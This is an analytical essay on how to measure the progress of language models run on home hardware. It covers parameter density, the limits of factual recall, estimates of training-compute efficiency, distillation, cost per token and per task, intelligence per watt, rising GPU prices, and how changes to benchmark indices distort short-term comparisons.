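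*Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 forum post mainly about a different paper, also criticizes the method because its reference models are tiny, so the effective size of a large model comes from a long extrapolation. The post also raises the possibility that density rises simply because developers use more and more computing to train small models. The formula is open to this objection because it fixes the reference models' training text at one trillion tokens and counts any benefit of training on 15 trillion as higher density. The machine's owner doesn't need to care about the cause, because extra training really does make a model better for its size. But the cause matters for future progress, because developers can't increase the training text tenfold every two years forever.

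### Facts don't compress

The best-tested limit to the densing law concerns factual memory. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training can fit more reasoning skill into the same number of parameters, but not more unrelated facts. A model that has learned to add doesn't need to store every sum, but it does need to store the year a university opened, because that can't be worked out from anything else. Storing the year takes about 9 bits, even if the rough period is known. Earlier experiments found that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter.

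Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to the research specialities of little-cited computer scientists, and gave them to open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of right answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a given size should also have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

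The paper has serious faults. Li generated it with AI agents in about four days, and *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting these and a scoring error cut Li's estimates of the size of some closed models by a factor of more than six. The flat trend remained after these corrections, and in checks that allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out thinking modes and changed the scoring. The post adds that the result refutes the densing law only for recall of rare facts, since scores on reasoning and programming tests have improved a great deal at any given size.

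This explains why small models can improve quickly in mathematics and coding while their factual knowledge barely changes. It also affects which architecture to choose. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predict its factual recall better than its active parameters do, although the forum post shows that the difference is smaller than it looks. Experts that rarely run still store facts, and the owner's machine needs enough memory to hold them.

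### Why training compute gives other numbers

Estimates of AI software progress often concern training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, rather than why models of the same size keep getting better.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, published version | Test score | Parameters | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability | Training compute | 6 |
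| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | Capability | Training compute, all stages | 10 (range 2 to 50) |
| "Catch-up" analysis | AA Index score | Training compute of the cheapest model | 16 to 60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score | Computing needed for the answers | 3 |

A smaller model can need more training compute to match a larger one. In the Chinchilla calculation above, an 8-billion-parameter model matches a 60-billion-parameter one by using 1.7 times as much training compute. That is a 7.5-fold improvement in density, but a decline in training efficiency. Mixture-of-experts models instead reduce training compute more than they reduce memory. Qwen3 30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5 72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, but its file is only 2.4 times smaller, which is the factor that matters to someone with a fixed amount of memory.

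Ho and colleagues got their factor of six by assuming that a model's capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute. Better software shifts the line upwards, so developers need less compute to reach the same capability. The result depends heavily on the line's slope, which comes from only 12 models in Meta's Llama families. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by that study's lead author, warns that estimates of software progress rest on little data and doubtful statistical assumptions. For example, one of the author's own papers treated all developers' software as equally good at any given time, and a critic argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than that paper estimated. Such doubts explain the wide range around the later best guess of ten.

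The highest estimate in the table comes from a post on an online forum. It measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an ability with less compute after someone first reaches it. For each score level on the AA Index, the post fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. On these lines, the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60.

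A critic replied that such a spread showed the method was unreliable, and that two models trained with unusually large amounts of computing, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. The author removed both and again got a median of 16, with an average of 44, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. Other objections stood: newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks, the questions have had more time to leak into training data, and reasoning models replace some training compute with computing at run time. The two disagreed about whether this last change should count as progress, but their forecasts were close. The author expected that matching a score first reached in September 2025 would take 20 times less computing within a year, and the critic expected about 13 times less. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so nobody can check the forecasts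 against the current scores.

Catch-up is the right idea for local models, because nearly all of them reach levels that larger models reached earlier. But the factor of 60 doesn't mean that the best model a home computer can run improves 60-fold in a year. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for open models is much lower. It counts every token in the answer and removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and it suggests that the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three a year. Longer answers therefore offset part of the reduction in model size that the densing law measures.

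### How much depends on the frontier?

People who follow the field closely disagree about how much of local models' progress depends on copying larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives copying the largest role. It proposes that distillation, which trains small models on the outputs of larger ones, is the main reason a given quality of answer needs less computing every year. On this view, small models would improve much more slowly if the largest models stopped improving.

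Cloutier and colleagues describe a broader dependence on leading laboratories. In their account, each period, such as the one that began with reasoning models, starts with a leading laboratory making an advance and pulling ahead. Others then work out what it did, reproduce it and catch up, and distillation speeds up this process. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, argues that a laboratory can learn from a strong teacher model some of what it would otherwise have to find through a more expensive search. It says this helps most in closing the last of the gap between a good base model and the frontier. It also credits Chinese laboratories with skilled researchers, good base models and substantial computing of their own.

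Spending figures support the idea that followers get help of some kind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open models, combined. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by six to ten times a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute should be a year or more behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the AA Index. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving its customers, and the lag on private tests is longer. But copying ideas or outputs would help explain why the lag is shorter than expected.

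There is also evidence that small models can improve without a teacher. *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models. In DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning alone reached 55%, eight points above Alibaba's finished version, and distillation added another seven. By that single comparison, about half of the gain needed no stronger model. The teacher made a much bigger difference on AIME, so the share depends on the subject.

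The evidence suggests that distillation plays a large role in how quickly local models follow, and a smaller one in whether they improve at all. The teacher doesn't have to be a closed model. DeepSeek and the Stanford group each used R1, an open model that had learned much of its reasoning by reinforcement learning, to improve a model that fits on a gaming card. If closed developers stopped others from training on their models' outputs, large open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro could still serve as teachers. Small models could keep learning from them for some time, but new teachers might arrive more slowly.

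## How can intelligence per dollar of hardware be measured?

Intelligence per dollar seems to rise when a better model comes out for a computer that someone has already paid for. If it is measured in the obvious way, by dividing a benchmark score by the price of the machine, the result can change completely when the same scores are written on a different scale.

### Why score divided by price misleads

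Suppose, hypothetically, that the best model on a $1,000 machine correctly answers 40% of a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and the best model on a $2,500 machine correctly answers 80%. On a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, the models have Elo ratings of 1,200 and 1,400, respectively.

| Scale | Small machine | Large machine | Small, per $1,000 | Large, per $1,000 | Apparent winner |
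|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 40 | 80 | 40 | 32 | small |
| Points above guessing (25%) | 15 | 55 | 15 | 22 | large |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 0.67 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.6 | large |
| Elo rating | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 560 | small |
| Elo rating minus 1,100 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 120 | large |

The machines, models and prices are the same in every row. The ratings in the last two rows also give identical predictions about who wins a vote, since only differences between Elo ratings matter. A ratio needs a scale with a real zero, like weight or length, and most benchmark scales don't have one. Zero on the Epoch Capabilities Index is an arbitrary point, like zero degrees Celsius, so it doesn't mean "no intelligence".

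Percentage scores have a nominal zero, but dividing them by price gives absurd results. A four-sided die costs about a dollar and would average 25% on GPQA Diamond by guessing, which is 25 points per dollar. A $2,500 graphics card running Qwen3.8-27B gets 0.036 points per dollar, about 700 times less. Negative scores are worse, because doubling the price for the same result looks like an improvement. Qwen3.8-27B scores −6 on AA-Omniscience, a factual test that subtracts points for wrong answers, which is −3 points per $1,000 on a $2,000 machine and −1.5 on a $4,000 machine.

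Even if a score has a sensible zero point, it may not be proportional to usefulness. Replacing Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3.8-27B on a 24 GB card raised the GPQA Diamond score per dollar by less than 2% but more than tripled the DeepSWE score per dollar. Neither figure measures how much more useful the card became. When Artificial Analysis revised its index, Qwen3.8-27B's points per dollar fell by more than 60%.

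A score per dollar doesn't work like a price per kilogram, because scores don't add up the way weights do. Two of the small machines cost $2,000 and together still run only a model that scores 40%.

### Measures that hold up

It is safer to fix either the money or the score and measure the other. Let p(H, t) be the price of machine H at date t. The best score that a budget P can buy is

A(P, t) = max { B(H, t) : p(H, t) ≤ P }.

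This method never divides a score by anything, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the choice of machine as long as the models stay in the same order. The size of a gain is still measured in the units of one test.

For someone who already owns a machine and isn't buying another, H is fixed, so A(P, t) reduces to B(H, t), and the progress between two dates is B(H, t₂) − B(H, t₁). The owner can use this rise in the best local score as the measure of "intelligence per dollar", because dividing by the machine's price would only scale every value by the same constant.

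The second measure fixes the score and looks for the cheapest machine that reaches it:

C(s, t) = min { p(H, t) : B(H, t) ≥ s }.

Dollars have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that the cost C has halved. The difficulty is choosing the score s. In September 2024, scoring 71% on MMLU-Pro required Qwen2.5 72B, which needs 44 GB at 4 bits, but scoring 69% required only the 32-billion-parameter version, which needs 20 GB. By early 2026, Qwen3.5-4B exceeded both scores in 2.5 GB. The memory required therefore fell 18-fold for the higher score but 8-fold for the lower one, though they differ by only two points. Anyone who uses this measure should report results for several scores and more than one test.

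The third measure counts correct answers or finished tasks and divides them by the cost of running the model. Finished tasks have a natural zero and can be added up, and a second machine really does finish twice as many. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, then

cost per finished task = c / q.

Gundlach and colleagues mention earlier work on this quantity, the "cost of pass", which fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

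On a home computer, the largest part of c may be the owner's time. Suppose an owner gives a model 100 jobs like those in DeepSWE and spends $5 worth of time checking each result, or $500 in all. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 13.3%, checking costs about $38 per finished job, compared with $12 for Qwen3.8-27B and $8 for Qwen4-35B-A3B. This measure treats all finished jobs as equally valuable, which they aren't, and doesn't account for the jobs that remain undone.

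### What a million tokens cost at home

The machine's own contribution to c starts with the cost of a token. For a card with price P, a life of L hours, a share of that life u spent generating text, a power draw of W kilowatts and an electricity price of e per kilowatt-hour,

cost per million tokens = (P / (L × u) + W × e) × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × v),

where v is the speed in tokens per second.

Suppose the card costs $2,500, lasts three years, draws 500 watts and writes 100 tokens a second, with electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Three years is 26,280 hours, so in constant use the card costs 9.5 cents an hour, and electricity adds 7.5 cents an hour. Writing a million tokens takes 2.78 hours, so it costs 26 cents for the card and 21 cents for electricity, or $0.47 in total.

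Few people keep a home computer generating text constantly. At 5% use, or 72 minutes a day, the purchase price is spread over one-twentieth as many hours, so the card's share of the cost rises to $5.28. Electricity stays at 21 cents, for a total of about $5.50.

A price of $2,500 is also out of date for a card of this class. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) reports a US price of $5,090 in September, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* reports an Amazon price of $8,500 in October. The table changes only the price.

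| Price of the card | Constant use | 25% use | 5% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $0.47 | $1.27 | $5.49 |
| $5,090 | $0.75 | $2.36 | $10.97 |
| $8,500 | $1.11 | $3.80 | $18.18 |

Cost per token depends far more on how much the owner uses the card than on its price. A buyer who spends $8,500 and keeps the card busy pays less per token than one who spends $2,500 and uses it for an hour a day.

The calculation leaves out the rest of the computer, the power that the card draws while idle, and resale. Replacing P with the card's loss in value accounts for resale. If the owner sells the $2,500 card for $1,000 after three years, the cost at 5% use falls from $5.49 to $3.38 per million tokens. If the owner would keep the card for games anyway, only the electricity counts, at 21 cents per million tokens.

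A new model can lower the cost per token on the same hardware. On an RTX 3090, Qwen4-35B-A3B generates 127 tokens a second, about three times the estimated speed of Qwen3.8-27B. Each token therefore takes about a third of the time and, if the power draw is the same, about a third of the electricity.

### The same tokens from a provider

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and competition keeps the price low. On 5 December 2026, the day after Qwen4 35B A3B came out, the price-comparison page *Qwen4 35B A3B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. Alibaba charged $0.36 per million tokens written and $0.06 per million tokens read. PrimeIntellect charged the least for tokens written, at $0.18 per million.

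That is less than the 21 cents of electricity in the example. Compared with Alibaba's price, the owner of the 500-watt card saves 15 cents per million tokens generated. The owner would have to generate about 34 billion tokens to recover $5,090, which would take more than ten years of nonstop use at 100 tokens a second.

The electricity for processing prompts locally costs much less than hosted services charge. At the speed InsiderLLM measured on an RTX 3090, a million prompt tokens take less than four minutes. Even at 500 watts, the electricity costs less than half a cent, while Alibaba charges six cents. Local hardware therefore compares better with hosted prices for work with long prompts and short outputs, but at six cents per million tokens, paying for a graphics card would still take an enormous number of prompt tokens.

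Providers can charge so little because they serve many people at once. A home card reads the model's weights from memory to produce one token for one user, while a data-centre chip can read them once to produce tokens for dozens of users. In *Intelligence per Watt*, a data-centre system gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per unit of energy when it handled 64 requests together as when it handled one at a time. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to buy a machine for running models locally. Better reasons are privacy, working offline and keeping a model that nobody can withdraw, which cost per token doesn't measure.

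### From tokens to tasks

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many more tokens, so Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task. For each test in its index, it adds up what the provider would charge for the text the model reads, including discounted rates for text already in the provider's cache, and for the reasoning and answers the model writes. It divides this sum by the number of tasks in the test, then averages the results across tests using the index's weights.

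Qwen3.8-27B cost $3.53 per task on this measure in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. Qwen4-35B-A3B costs $0.55, as 智东西 reports, and scores 25, up from 20. The cost per task fell by a factor of 6.4 between the two releases, which were less than four months apart.

These are providers' prices, which don't track an owner's costs. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, costs $0.59 per task and writes about 152,000 tokens. Its developer charges $0.50 per million tokens written, so writing accounts for only about 8 cents. Nearly all the rest must be for reading, because an agent sends its growing context back to the model at every step, and the provider charges for it each time, even if at a discount. Writing is also a small part of Qwen3.8-27B's $3.53 per task. In October, *Qwen3.8 27B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed output prices between $0.50 and $2.50 per million tokens. Even at the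 highest price, writing 110,000 tokens costs 28 cents, less than a tenth of the total.

At home, software that keeps the KV cache between steps has to process only the new text, so most of the time and electricity goes to writing output. Qwen3.8-27B spends about 43 minutes writing its output for one task. At an RTX 3090's rated power of 350 watts, that uses a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, or about 4 cents' worth of electricity. Qwen4-35B-A3B would write the same amount in 14 minutes, using little more than a cent's worth. Alibaba says that the new model needs fewer steps and shorter reasoning, so the real saving may be larger. Either way, the owner is more likely to notice the half hour or so saved per task than the few cents.

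Another weakness of cost per task is that it includes failed attempts and can rise along with ability. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the index, 18 points more than its predecessor, but writes about four times as many tokens and costs almost six times as much per task. Its points per dollar are therefore about 60% lower, which would make it look worse than its predecessor.

Counting finished tasks is more useful, and the result depends on the kind of work. On AutomationBench-AA, the office-automation test, success rose from 5% to 46%. If the cost of an attempt rose sixfold there too, a dollar buys about 50% more finished tasks than before. On FrontierCode 2.0, success rose from 5% to 25%, so under the same assumption a dollar buys slightly fewer. But someone whose task the old model could never finish would gladly pay the higher price.

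The owner can also choose how much the model reasons, which affects the cost per task, so cost comparisons should always state the reasoning level. At its lowest level, Qwen3.8-27B cost $0.26 per task on the August version of the index. That figure isn't directly comparable with $3.53, because the November index has longer tasks.

OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna is cheaper to use than hosted versions of the small open models above. It costs $0.15 per task, roughly a quarter of the cost of the cheapest of them, and scores 28 on the index, higher than any of them.

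### Intelligence per watt

The largest study of how efficiently local models use a machine measures intelligence per unit of electrical power instead of per dollar. *Intelligence per Watt*, by a team at Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested more than 20 local models on eight kinds of processor. It used about a million questions: 500,000 real prompts to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning problems, and 38,500 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. None of the questions had follow-ups.

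For each model and machine, the team calculated

intelligence per watt = average accuracy / average power draw.

Exam answers counted as accurate if they matched the official ones. For the reasoning problems, a language model compared each response with a known answer. Chat prompts have no official answer, so a language model judged whether the local model's reply was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The team measured the processor's power every 50 milliseconds and warns that such readings can be off by 10% to 15%.

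To measure progress, the team paired what it considered the best local model of each year with a leading processor from that year. The last column of the table is accuracy divided by intelligence per watt.

| Year | Model | Machine | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
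| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

The 5.3-fold rise in accuracy per watt is the product of a 3.1-fold rise in accuracy, which the team credits to better models, and a 1.7-fold gain from better hardware, which matches the fall in power.

Someone who kept the 2023 machine would get neither factor in full. Its Quadro RTX 6000 has 24 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-120B takes up about 64 GB at 4 bits, so the best model of 2025 doesn't fit. Part of the factor credited to models therefore comes from a machine with more memory. Qwen3-14B, also in the study, would fit easily, and it answered 60.0% of the questions on average. With that model, accuracy on a fixed 24 GB card rose about 2.6-fold, and the rise would be somewhat larger if a bigger model such as Qwen3-32B did better.

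The study's size limit hides this, because it counts only active parameters: a model qualifies as local if it uses no more than 20 billion parameters per token, whatever its total. That is a reasonable rule for speed and power, and the team checked separately that each model fitted on the machine it used. But by the rule alone, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would qualify as local with its 16 billion active parameters, even though its files take up 510 GB.

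The choice of models and hardware also affects the result. The team's table lists Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, Mistral's name for its base model, which isn't trained to answer questions. If the team used that version instead of the one trained to answer questions, the 2023 accuracy is too low and the rise since then too steep. The hardware comparison also covers more than two years of progress, since Nvidia's data sheet for the "2023" card dates from March 2019. Llama 3.1 8B was hardly the best local model of 2024, since Qwen2.5 32B would have fitted on the same card.

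Intelligence per watt ignores how long each answer takes. If two equally accurate machines both draw 200 watts, but one takes ten seconds per answer and the other takes a minute, they have the same intelligence per watt even though the slower one uses six times the energy. The study therefore also reports accuracy per joule. A joule is one watt for one second, so this is the number of correct answers per unit of energy, and it passes the test that score per dollar fails. It rose 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware, since newer processors are faster and draw less power, so most of the gain went to people who bought a new machine.

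The study also reports that local models could handle 88.7% of the questions, counting a question as handled if any of the models solved it. The best single model solved about 71%. To reach 88.7%, an owner would have to know in advance which model to ask for each question.

The team also simulated a day with 80.2 million questions, in which a program called a router sent easy ones to small models on Apple computers and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. Even when the router chose correctly only 80% of the time, the total cost was 59% lower than with the large model alone. This suggests that an owner could also measure a local machine's value by how much it saves on hosted models. The saving would be small for someone who would otherwise use a cheap hosted model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, but it could be substantial for someone who would otherwise send everything to an expensive frontier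 model.

### Falling prices for a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues ask in *The Price of Progress* how much less it costs each year to reach the same score from a provider. They collected old token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, from April 2024 to October 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens that Epoch AI's test runs had used. For GPQA Diamond this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted the formula

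log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point is harder to gain. The term β₁ absorbs the effect of a higher score, so β₂ shows how prices change at an equal score. The study never divides a score by a price.

The cost of equal performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. A test run that cost $100 one year would cost $10 to $20 the next. Including all the other models made the measured decline almost half as fast. The data had only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, too few to establish that the cost fell on that test.

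The average covers large differences between levels of ability. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more. Newly reached scores also tend to start expensive, which leaves more room for the price to fall.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Price per token does not account for the longer answers that reasoning models produce. The higher estimates also start a year earlier, when the market was young and prices may have fallen unusually fast.

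Much of the decline in price doesn't help someone with a fixed machine. Providers cut prices when competition forces them to accept smaller profits, when they buy better chips, or when models need less computing for the same result. Only the last of these also helps the machine's owner. To isolate it, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

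They point out that this resembles the 3.1 in *Intelligence per Watt*, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because the first number is the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score, while the second is a two-year rise in accuracy. That accuracy started at 23%, so it could not have risen much more than fourfold. An owner gets the factor of three as faster answers or lower electricity use at the same score. To get a higher score instead, the owner has to use it to run a model that thinks longer or does more computation, provided that the model fits on the machine.

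### When the same machine costs more

Graphics cards got more expensive in 2026, although studies of computing progress usually assume that hardware gets cheaper. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, blamed rising costs for the cards' memory and a lack of sales discounts in August. Later that month, TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026), a survey of ten countries, found the sharpest increases among Nvidia's GeForce cards. TechSpot's next survey, *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), found that prices had risen by 35% in three months.

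In Germany, the price of an RTX 5090 rose to about 2.5 times Nvidia's list price of €2,099. The cheapest one cost more than €5,200 in September, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). In October, Tom's Hardware reported rumours that Nvidia would stop making the card, probably to free manufacturing capacity for AI processors. An Nvidia executive reportedly denied this but said that supplies were limited.

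For people who already had a card, none of this changed B(H, t). For a new buyer, models improved but prices rose, and whether score per dollar went up or down depends on the benchmark. From August to early December, the best DeepSWE score on a 24 GB card rose by 46%, from 42.2% to 61.8%. Prices rose by 35%, so score per dollar rose by 8%. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best score rose by 25%, from 20 to 25, so score per dollar fell by 7%.

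The measures with a fixed budget or a fixed score show the conflict more clearly. A(P, t), the best score for a budget, can fall if hardware prices rise faster than models improve. For example, a buyer with €2,500 could afford an RTX 5090 at its list price, but in September 2026 the card cost more than €5,000, so that buyer now has to choose a card with less memory.

The loss of ability may still be small, because good models need less memory than they used to. A 16 GB card can hold a compressed Qwen3.8-27B that solves 93% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. 智东西 cites Unsloth's statement that a 3-bit Qwen4-35B-A3B needs 18 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk space, so it can run on a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory. If the price per gigabyte of fast memory doubles in a year, the cheapest machine for a given score still gets cheaper if the memory needed falls by more than roughly half. The densing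 law implies a much faster fall, at least for skills other than recalling facts. Checking whether C(s, t) fell in 2026 would require both the scores and dated prices for whole computers, including their RAM and disks.

Second-hand prices have risen too. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026) reports that the RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX each rose 27% over six weeks of tracking. This is a gain on paper for owners, but in one sense it also makes keeping a card more expensive. Suppose an owner paid $2,500 for a card, could sell it today for $4,000, and expects to get $1,500 for it in three years. Keeping it for those three years costs $2,500 in lost resale value, the same amount as in the running-cost example, even though the owner buys nothing new. An owner whose card breaks also has to replace it at the higher price or accept a smaller machine with a lower B.

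## What can three or six months of data show?

Three months of data can show that one model beats another, but rarely how fast local models are improving. The best score on a fixed machine can stay flat for months and then jump in a day, so the measured gain depends on whether the window includes a jump. Six months of data usually include some progress, but the amount measured still depends heavily on the starting date.

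### Sliding a window along the record

Epoch AI's table of small open models gives the record GPQA Diamond score on any date from late 2023 to August 2025. To see how much the choice of window matters, we can subtract the record on the first day of each month, starting in November 2023, from the record three or six months later. This gives 19 three-month windows and 16 six-month windows.

| Window | Size cap | Smallest gain | Median gain | Largest gain |
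|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 billion | 0 points | 7.6 points | 20.0 points |
| 3 months | 28 billion | 0 points | 5.1 points | 19.5 points |
| 6 months | 40 billion | 11.4 points | 18.0 points | 29.0 points |
| 6 months | 28 billion | 5.0 points | 18.0 points | 30.9 points |

The average three-month gain is about eight points under both caps, but hardly any single window is close to that. Moving a window by one day can change the gain a lot. Under the 28-billion cap, the best score rose from 38% on 11 December 2024 to 57.5% the next day, when Microsoft released Phi-4. This raised the gain over the preceding three months from 2 points to 21.5.

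The size of the machine can matter just as much. From 1 September to 1 December 2024, the record rose by 20 points under the higher cap and by 2 under the lower one.

Smaller models can improve during a window in which B doesn't. B on a 24 GB card, the record under the 28-billion cap, stayed at 68.9% from 1 May to 1 August 2025. During those months DeepSeek released a version of Qwen3 8B that scored 61%, about twice what Llama 3 8B scored a year earlier, which was a large gain for owners of small laptops.

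A simple model shows how much of this is luck. Suppose records arrive at random, at the average rate under the 28-billion cap, which was seven in 22 months. A window with m records on average then contains exactly k with probability

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

At a rate of seven records in 22 months, the expected number of records in three months, m, is 0.95. The chance of no record is 38%, of one record 37%, and of two or more 25%. Over six months, the chance of no record falls to 15%. The relative uncertainty of the count is roughly 1/√m, so estimating the rate to within 25% takes about 16 records, or more than four years of data. The size of each step also varies, so the pace in points is even less certain than the count.

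### When the index changes between the two dates

Measuring progress over a few months also requires using the same test at the start and the end. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA Index) didn't allow this in the autumn of 2026 because the test changed. Artificial Analysis reported that Qwen3.8-27B, at its highest reasoning level, scored 52 in August on version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives the same model 34 on version 4.3, which was used in September and October. The model scores 20 on version 5.

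Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in December, is five points ahead of the previous best local model when both are scored on the same version of the benchmark. Their launch-day scores, 25 for the new model and 52 for the old one, come from different versions, so comparing them would give the false impression that the best local model had lost half its ability.

Artificial Analysis changed the index because the leading models had become too capable for it. The firm had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, but released an interim version on 4 September. This version removed GPQA Diamond, added two tests of office work and long documents, and corrected the grading (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some correct programs in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had failed only because they exceeded the old time limit.

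Later that month, version 4.3 brought in harder tests of command-line work and office automation. Version 5, released on 27 October, added tests of coding and scientific work and dropped three older ones. By then, none of the nine tests from August remained in its original form.

Some of the changes lower scores almost automatically. The second version of CritPt, a test of research-level physics, has 70 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solved those 30 and five others would score 50% on the full set but 12.5% on the remaining 40.

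The table follows the effect test by test for another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists the model's result on each test, and the firm publishes the weight of each test in each version. The table multiplies each result by the test's weight, after converting Elo ratings into percentages with the firm's formula, (Elo − 500) / 2,000. Ranges are estimates for tests on which the model has no published score.

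| Test | Score | Points in version 4.3 | Points in version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 54% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| GDPval-AA (office tasks) | 57% | 5.7 | dropped |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51% | 5.1 | dropped |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 80% | 4.0 | dropped |
| AutomationBench-AA (office automation) | 56% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
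| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 16% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 38% | 3.8 | 3–4, in a revised form |
| CritPt (physics) | 11% | 1.1 | 0–1, harder questions only |
| AA-Omniscience (facts) | −10 | about 5 | about 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 27% | not included | 4.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | not published | not included | 0–1.5 |
| Total | | about 40 | about 26–30 |

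The total for version 4.3 matches the published score of 40, so the method works at least for that version. The three dropped tests supplied almost 15 of those 40 points. Their replacements supply only four to six because they are much harder. This difference accounts for most of the fall.

A change to an index can also make progress look smaller than it was. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, released in February, a score of 42. Qwen3.8-27B launched in August with 52, which is 10 points higher, but the firm had changed the index in June, and the score of a related model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, dropped from 37 to 30. Qwen3.5-27B was five points ahead of that model in April and four ahead in a later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)*. It would therefore have scored about 34 or 35 in August, which makes the real gain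 about 17 points.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also change after publication, though less abruptly. Epoch AI earlier scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, but a later fit in its data gives 154.6 and 161.7. The gap grew from 2.8 points to 7.1, although neither model had changed. The frontier gains about 14 points a year, so an error of two points equals almost two months of progress. It is therefore safer to compare two dates using a single ECI fit or Artificial Analysis' Progress Index than using the scores published on each date.

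### One release, two machines

On a 24 GB graphics card, the result for the latest window again depends on a single day. 智东西 reports that Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B, which all fit on the card, were tied at 20 on version 5 of the index by late November. The best score therefore shows no gain over the three months to 3 December, but a gain of five points over the three months to 4 December.

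Someone with 128 GB of unified memory could also choose Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) describes its open release on 26 August, more than three months before Qwen4-35B-A3B. The 125 billion parameters in the title exclude a lookup table of 51 billion, so the total is 176 billion, according to SemiAnalysis.

The model should fit in memory, by the same arithmetic used for other models. At 4.9 bits each, its 125 billion parameters take up 77 GB. The table can stay on the SSD or be loaded into memory, where it would take up roughly 29 GB if it compresses as well as Qwen4's. The model should also be fast enough, because with 6 billion parameters active per token, the bandwidth limit on a DGX Spark is about 74 tokens a second.

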